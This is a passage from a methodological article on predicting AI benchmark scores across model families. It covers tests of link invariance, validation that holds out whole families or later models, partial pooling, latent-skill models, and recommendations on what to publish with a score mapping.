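When the groups contain several families, as open and closed models do, a permutation test should reassign whole families rather than individual models. Otherwise it treats closely related models as independent evidence. Three open and three closed families can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however many models each family has. With four of each, there are 35 possible splits and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

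One can estimate a standard error by repeatedly resampling whole families with replacement within each group and refitting the group links and the pooled link. To compare two individual families, one would instead resample base models within each family, keeping all versions of a base model together. In both cases, an interval for the signed gap, e_j(x) − e(x), is easier to interpret than one for RMSD, which can't be negative and so tends to be above zero even when there is no real difference.

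Refitting every link matters because the same models determine both the links and the scores being compared. Jewsbury (2025), in *Standard Error Estimation for Subpopulation Non-invariance*, shows that treating the link's error as independent, or ignoring it, substantially overstates the standard errors of differences between groups. Tests based on those standard errors can miss real differences.

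### Applying the test to AI benchmarks

Sha and Zhao, Jin and colleagues, Zheng and Yang, and CAISI all compare groups of AI models, but they report correlations, distances between subspaces, reversed rankings and raw scores instead of RMSD or REMSD. Some of their published figures allow rough calculations.

CAISI's two reports give scores for five closed and two open models on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench. The closed models lead by 7.5 points (1.24 standard deviations) on SWE-bench Verified and 21.2 points (1.38 standard deviations) on PortBench. The shortcut formula gives a REMSD of 0.07. With so few models and a correlation of 0.82, chance alone would typically produce about 0.25. The data are therefore compatible with open and closed models sharing the same link between the two evaluations, but also with a sizeable difference between their links.

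Jin and colleagues' averages suggest much more clearly that the mapping differs between groups, since instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B nearly tie on BBH but are 22 points apart on MATH. Calculating REMSD and its uncertainty would require the individual scores.

Straight links can also produce false alarms when the relation is curved, as it is between WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A mid-level family and a strong family would have very different straight links even if all their models lay on the same curve. Under the ECI formula, the relation is a straight line on the logit scale, so researchers should convert percentage scores to logits before fitting the links. Dorans and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a simulation where test Y was harder than test X but had the same mixture of skills. Straight links between observed scores differed slightly by group, while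 equipercentile links, which can curve, stayed close together.

Brennan warns that a link can be the same across sexes and across ethnic groups but differ across combinations of sex and ethnicity. Similarly, a mapping could be the same for open and closed models, and for reasoning and non-reasoning models, but different for open reasoning models.

### The dispute over the demand for invariance

Testing specialists disagree about how strictly to apply the requirement. Petersen, writing as a practitioner, thinks every equating depends on the population to some degree. In her extreme example, a group of people guess every answer on two forms of different difficulty. They score the same on both, so a link fitted to their scores makes no adjustment for difficulty. AI models too weak to beat chance on a multiple-choice benchmark would have the same effect. Petersen recommends choosing the population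 carefully and stating it in the exam's technical manual.

Brennan considers the RMSD measures useful but objects to using them as the only test of whether two scores are interchangeable. In one of his examples, which links science tests from two American testing programmes, the ITED and the ACT, the two checks disagreed. REMSD between the sexes was 0.101, below the threshold of 0.12, but the average difference between the men's link and the women's link was 0.86 points, above the threshold of 0.5. This happened mainly because REMSD compares each sex's link with the pooled link, which lies about halfway between them, so it measures only about half the distance from one to the other. Comparing two model families' links directly is therefore safer for finding out how differently the families convert.

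A link can also be invariant and still be wrong. For example, leaving every score unchanged would be perfectly invariant. In a study of the SAT, also in von Davier and Liu's collection, Neil Dorans and colleagues linked forms of the verbal test through a set of mathematics questions. These links differed slightly less between men and women than links based on verbal questions, but they converted verbal scores poorly.

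When the mapping differs between groups, the statistical remedy is to fit a separate one for each. Exam boards rarely do this, because they would have to give different results to two candidates from different groups with the same raw score. Predicting AI benchmark scores doesn't raise this fairness problem, so a researcher can use one mapping for Qwen models and another for Llama models if there are enough models in each family to fit both.

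Requiring a mapping to be the same in every group of models suits claims of equivalence, such as the claim that a 70 on one benchmark is equivalent to an 80 on another regardless of who built the model. Two benchmarks that test different mixtures of skills will rarely support such a claim. Dorans and colleagues would call the link between them a concordance, a conversion that applies to the population it came from. A concordance can still be useful if its publisher states which models it covers. A regression fitted to the same models can also predict missing scores for similar models.

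Invariance is more reasonable to expect between two versions of the same benchmark, for example when its maintainers replace old questions with new ones of the same kind. If most model families follow the same mapping but one does unusually well on the old version relative to the new one, its developer may have trained on the old questions. A different balance of skills in the new version could produce the same result, so the maintainers would need to check the content of both versions before attributing the difference to training.

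## Predicting scores for model families left out of the fit

People usually use a score mapping to predict the Y score of a model outside the sample, often one from a new family. Researchers can estimate the prediction error by hiding some models' Y scores, fitting the mapping to the other models and comparing its predictions with the hidden scores. If they choose the hidden models at random, most of these will share a family with models in the fit, so the estimated error will usually be too low for a new family.

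### Why siblings in the fit matter

The earlier example with two families of three models, where Y falls as X rises within each family, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a researcher removes one model, refits, predicts the removed model's Y score, and repeats this for every model. Fitting a separate line for each family gives no error, because the two remaining models in the family determine its line exactly. Fitting a single line to all the models typically gives an error of 13 points.

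If the researcher leaves out all of family A instead, the line through family B predicts Y scores of 100, 95 and 90 for models that actually scored 60, 55 and 50, so every prediction is 40 points too high. The same six models therefore give an error of 0, 13 or 40 points, depending on the method and on what the researcher leaves out.

The gap is smaller when there are more families. Suppose there are F families with many models each, and they follow parallel lines. The heights of these lines have a standard deviation of ω, and models scatter around their own family's line with a standard deviation of σ. The typical error of a single line for all models is then

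- √(σ² + ω² · (F − 1)/F) for models held out at random
- √(σ² + ω² · F/(F − 1)) for a family held out as a whole

With five families, σ = 3 points and ω = 4 points, the error is 4.7 points in the random test and 5.4 points for a new family. Giving each family a separate intercept reduces the error in the random test to about 3 points, but the error for a new family is still 5.4 points because the mapping has no intercept for that family. Someone relying on a random test would therefore greatly overestimate how much separate intercepts help predict a new family's scores.

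### Running the tests

A leave-one-family-out test works as follows:

1. Assign every model to a family before looking at any errors. A merged model belongs to the families of all its parents.
2. Remove every model in one family.
3. Repeat the whole fit on the remaining models, including the choice of curve and of predictors.
4. Predict the removed models' Y scores from their X scores, and record whether each prediction is too high or too low.
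5. Put the family back and do the same for the next one.
6. Average the errors within each family, then across families, so that a family with 60 models doesn't outweigh one with 5.

The signs of the errors in step 4 distinguish an offset from scatter. If the predictions for one family are all about 6 points too low, that family lies on a higher line. If they are too low as often as too high, a different line wouldn't predict the family's scores much better.

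A leave-later-models-out test imitates forecasting:

1. Choose a cut-off date and fit the mapping to models released before it.
2. Predict the Y scores of models released in the following months.
3. Move the cut-off forward and repeat.

Many later models belong to families already in the fit, so testing on them mainly shows how well the mapping works for new versions of known models. To simulate a new developer's first release, the researcher should also leave out the older models from the same family.

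### From one question to another

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of transfer between families in *Anchor Points*, comparing single questions instead of whole benchmarks. They used 87 model-prompt combinations in four groups: BERT-style models fine-tuned for each task, GPT-style models, instruction-tuned models, and OpenAI models. For each question in six language-understanding tasks, they recorded the probability each model gave to the correct answer. For pairs of questions whose probabilities correlated above 0.8 within one group, they fitted a line and applied it to the other groups.

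Prediction errors were mostly low, and lowest when the fit included models from every group. Lines fitted to the BERT-style models predicted other models' scores poorly. Prompted models that did better on one ambiguous sentence from a film review did worse on another sentence, but the BERT-style models showed no such relation. The researchers had trained the BERT-style models on the task itself and only prompted the others, which may explain the difference.

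Vivek and colleagues also used a model's answers to 30 questions to predict its other answers on a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing. The predictions matched 89% of the answers of DeBERTa, a BERT-style model, and 76% of those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. For OpenAI's text-curie-001 they matched only 54%, little better than a coin toss. The 60 models in the fit were drawn at random from all four groups, so they almost certainly included other OpenAI models. Including models from the same family in the fit makes a good prediction more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

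### From a tenth of a benchmark to the whole

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* directly compares random and held-out-family tests, using 448 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each method was given 30 models' answers to a benchmark and used a tenth of the questions to predict other models' scores on the whole benchmark. The held-out-family tests left out one family at a time: Qwen (58 or 59 models, depending on the benchmark), Google (20), Meta's Llama (20), IBM's Granite (19) and 01.AI (19). A separate test used the weakest 70% of models to predict the scores of the strongest 30%.

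The table gives typical errors in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks in the first two columns of results and seven in the last.

| Method | How it predicts | Random models held out | Family held out | Strongest 30% held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | Informative questions that don't duplicate one another, with a curved regression | 1.90 | 1.92 | 8.58 |
| mRMR+ | The same questions, with a linear regression | 2.21 | 2.11 | 9.14 |
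| Search++ | The best of 10,000 random sets of questions, with a curved regression | 2.28 | 2.28 | 8.51 |
| gp-IRT | Item response theory combined with a weighted average | 2.33 | 2.61 | 4.10 |
| Search+ | The best of 10,000 random sets, with a linear regression | 2.45 | 2.56 | 8.35 |
| AIPW | Random questions, adjusted using other models' answers | 3.04 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Random | Average score on random questions | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.84 |
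| Anchor Points | Weighted average over representative questions | 4.54 | 5.43 | 10.11 |

Leaving out a family raised the best method's error by only 0.02 points, well within the margin of error of 0.18. The true increase may be a little larger. The error of the Random method, which doesn't use other models' answers, fell from 3.51 to 3.34, which suggests that the held-out families were slightly easier to predict. Agreement between predicted and true rankings (Kendall's τ) fell for all eight methods, by 0.005 to 0.036. Range restriction probably explains some of that drop, since models in the same family tend to have more similar scores.

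This was a fairly mild test of transfer. The family labels match the names of the accounts that publish the models, so versions of Llama or Qwen fine-tuned by others could have stayed in the fit. The task is also much easier than predicting a different benchmark, because each model answers a tenth of the benchmark's own questions. A tenth of the MATH questions would show most of the 22-point gap between the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but their BBH scores would show none of it.

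Leaving out the strongest models increased the error far more. The error of mRMR++ rose to 8.58 points, and to 11.36 when the fit used only the weakest half of the models. A plain average over random questions then beat every method except AIPW. In the family test, by contrast, the 30 models in the fit still covered the full range of scores. For this task, at least, covering the new models' level of ability mattered much more than including their relatives. New models are often stronger than old ones, so a test that leaves out later models will probably give results closer to the last column.

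### From some benchmarks to others

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) addressed the harder problem of predicting scores on one benchmark from scores on entirely different ones. Their dataset, WildScores, has 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, about 10% of the possible configuration-benchmark pairs. They sorted the configurations into 316 release groups, each containing related configurations of one developer's base model. With 354 configurations in 316 groups, at least 278 groups contain only one configuration, so a release group is usually much smaller than a model family.

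They also sorted the benchmarks into families that share questions or derive from one another. For example, the multilingual test MGSM belongs with GSM8K, which it came from. Without this step, a prediction for MGSM could look good merely because GSM8K was among the predictors. The test has three steps:

1. Divide the benchmark families into five blocks and remove one block.
2. Use the remaining benchmarks to estimate a single ability for each model, with a separate S-shaped curve for each benchmark.
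3. For each removed benchmark, fit a rising curve from ability to score on four fifths of the release groups, and predict the scores of the rest.

The average absolute error was 5.18 points using the estimated ability and 6.19 points using a plain average of each model's standardised scores instead. For comparison, mRMR++ had an average absolute error of 1.50 points when it predicted held-out families from a tenth of a benchmark. The models and benchmarks differ, but the 5.18-point error is more than three times as large, which is consistent with the first task being harder.

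The error for a new developer's model is probably larger than 5 points. Lin and Lin held out release groups only in step 3, and even then the curve could still be fitted to the same developer's other releases. Holding out all of a developer's models at once would better test transfer.

They did test how one developer affects the estimated abilities, using a denser table from the company Artificial Analysis with 14 benchmarks. Adding between 43 and 81 configurations from a single developer barely changed the ranking of the other models (Spearman's ρ was at least 0.9999). But a stable ranking is little evidence that score mappings are stable too. The ranking would stay the same even if the extra models lowered every predicted Y score by 5 points.

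Gaps in the data were a bigger problem. Lin and Lin took a nearly complete table of scores for 30 older models and deleted some to imitate the gaps in WildScores. This lowered the average correlation between estimated ability and scores on held-out benchmarks from 0.23 to 0.08. In another test, they kept only a quarter of the scores. The correlation was 0.17 when they chose these at random and 0.11 when they strongly favoured high scores, as developers might when deciding what to publish.

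Mixed testing conditions had a smaller effect. Removing 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in version or settings raised the correlation on WildScores from 0.794 to 0.815, for the same models and held-out benchmarks. The removal also changed which subjects the remaining benchmarks covered, which may explain some of the increase.

### One fit per family

If families follow different curves, an obvious remedy is to fit each one separately. Jin and colleagues tried this on derivatives of Qwen2.5-14B, one of the base models whose subspaces they had compared. They hid some of the derivatives' scores and filled the gaps by matrix completion, which looks for the full table that minimises

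Σ (known score − filled-in score)² + λ · (sum of the table's singular values)

The singular values measure the strength of the independent patterns in the table, so the penalty λ favours tables that a few patterns can explain. The researchers hid either scattered scores or whole blocks of them, and ran the method once on the Qwen2.5-14B derivatives alone and once on the whole leaderboard. They report a notably lower error for the fit to the derivatives alone, although it used only 332 models instead of 4,576.

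A different relation between benchmarks may not have caused the improvement. The whole leaderboard's three main directions describe the Qwen2.5-14B derivatives unusually well, leaving about 5% of the length of their score vectors unexplained, compared with 9% for all models. Models in the same family also tend to have similar scores, which makes a missing score easier to guess. Filling in each missing score with the family's average would show how much of the gain comes from this similarity alone.

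Fitting a family separately requires many models from that family with scores on both evaluations. This can't be done for a new family, and for a family with three or four models the fit would mostly reflect noise.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between one line for everyone and one line per family. The formula is

Y = (α + u_f) + (β + v_f) · (X − mean_X) + error

Here α and β describe the common line, and u_f and v_f are family f's departures from its intercept and slope. The method assumes that these departures vary around zero and estimates their spread from the data. Ignoring differences in slope, its estimate of a family's offset is the average distance of the family's n models from the common line, multiplied by

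n / (n + σ²/ω²)

With σ = 3 and ω = 4, this factor is 0.64 for a family with one earlier model and 0.95 for a family with ten. If a family's only earlier model scored 10 points above the line, the prediction for its next model would rise by 6.4 points. The table shows the typical errors for these values, assuming there are enough other families to estimate the common line precisely.

| Earlier models from the family | Common line | Family's own intercept | Partial pooling |
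|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Most of the gain in prediction accuracy comes from including one earlier model from the same family, so it is worth testing even one on both evaluations. Partial pooling improves on a separate intercept for each family mainly when the family has few models.

For a family with no earlier scores, the prediction is the same as the common line's, but the method gives a more honest margin of error. If the departures in intercept and slope are independent, the typical error for a new family is

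√(σ² + ω² + ω_v² · (X − mean_X)²)

where ω_v is the standard deviation of the slopes. The margin widens away from the average X score, where differences in slope matter more. It is only as good as the estimate of ω, though, and five families are not enough for a precise one. An estimate of 4 points from five families would have a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4 to 11.5, even if each family's offset were known exactly.

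The estimated slope can still mix the within-family and between-family slopes, as in Hamaker and Grasman's simulations, so the regression should include each family's average X score as a separate predictor.

### Family-specific latent variables

Partial pooling needs a new set of offsets for every pair of benchmarks, and 40 benchmarks form 780 pairs. One can instead describe each family by a few unobserved skill levels and derive all the offsets from those:

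skill k of model m = z_fk + γ_k · log(training compute of m)

expected score on benchmark b = logistic(Σ a_bk · skill k − d_b)

The latent variable z_fk is the family's level of skill k at a given amount of compute, γ_k is how fast the skill grows with compute, a_bk is how much benchmark b depends on the skill, and d_b sets the benchmark's difficulty.

The earlier example with knowledge and reasoning shows how this can help. The model from family A scores 60 on X and 66 on the knowledge-heavy test Z, which together imply a score of 54 on the reasoning-heavy test Y. A mapping from X alone that predicted 60 would be 6 points too high. Making this correction doesn't require testing any family A model on Y.

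A new family therefore needs only one model with scores on a suitable range of benchmarks. That model's estimated skill levels can then help predict the scores of a larger, untested model in the family, provided the developer discloses the training compute and keeps a similar training recipe. If no model in the family has scores, the best available guess for z_fk is the average across other families.

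Knowing a model's family may add little to the prediction once the model has scores on many benchmarks. If Ruan and colleagues are right that models with the same skills get the same scores whatever their family, then knowing the family would not improve a prediction based on good measurements of the model's skills.

### More ability dimensions

One can also add abilities to the common-scale model without using families, as in the four-axis version of Epoch AI's index. With K abilities, the formula becomes

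expected score = logistic(Σ a_bk · C_mk − d_b), summed over k = 1 to K

where C_mk is model m's ability on axis k. This can help with the first model from a new developer, because the abilities come from that model's own scores. But it needs more of them. Four abilities could fit Epoch AI's minimum of four scores per model almost perfectly without being right. A Bayesian fit avoids extreme estimates by pulling them towards typical values, but then those assumptions do much of the work.

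Each extra ability used as a predictor also adds random error. In the example, the formula Y = 2X − Z removes the families' 6-point offset. If X and Z each have a random error of 2 points, the prediction's error is √(4 · 2² + 2²), or 4.5 points, compared with √(6² + 2²), or 6.3 points, using X alone. Adding Z improves the prediction here, but would make it worse if the offset were 3 points.

Lin and Lin measured the gain from a related correction. They started with a model's single ability and added an adjustment for how far it had beaten or missed expectations on benchmarks with similar descriptions:

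adjusted ability = C_m + c · (weighted average of the model's surprises on similar benchmarks)

In the best version, with the same c for every model, the rank correlation with held-out benchmarks rose from 0.817 to 0.830 and the average absolute error fell from 5.18 to 5.04 points, a reduction of only 3%. The improvement may be small because similar descriptions are a poor guide to which benchmarks need the same skills, or because much of the remaining error is specific to individual benchmarks. Adding more abilities would not reduce benchmark-specific error. For example, if a developer trained a model on one benchmark's type of question, the effect might not show in the model's scores on other benchmarks.

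### What to publish with a mapping

Someone who wants to apply a published mapping to a new model needs to know how the model compares with those in the sample. The publisher should state:

- **Every model, its release date and its family**, with the rule for assigning families. Grouping by publishing account, as in the held-out-family test, can leave close relatives in the fit.
- **The range of scores on both evaluations.** On the Open LLM Leaderboard, missing the strongest models raised the best method's error by nearly 7 points, while missing a family hardly changed it.
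- **Which scores are missing, and who reported the others.** Lin and Lin's results got worse when they imitated real gaps in the data, and selective reporting of high scores did more harm than random gaps.
- **The version and settings of each evaluation.** Removing benchmarks with inconsistent settings improved the predictions on WildScores.
- **Separate errors for random models, held-out families and later models.** In the six-model example, the same method had no error for a model with siblings in the fit and a 40-point error for a new family.
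- **Each family's average signed error and number of models.** Partial pooling can turn these into a correction for the family's next model, and their spread gives a margin of error for new families.

A publisher who presents the mapping as a conversion between equivalent scores should also report the RMSD between families. Releasing the table of scores would let users add their own family and repeat the fit. In the partial-pooling example, adding one earlier model from the family would have reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 3.8 points.
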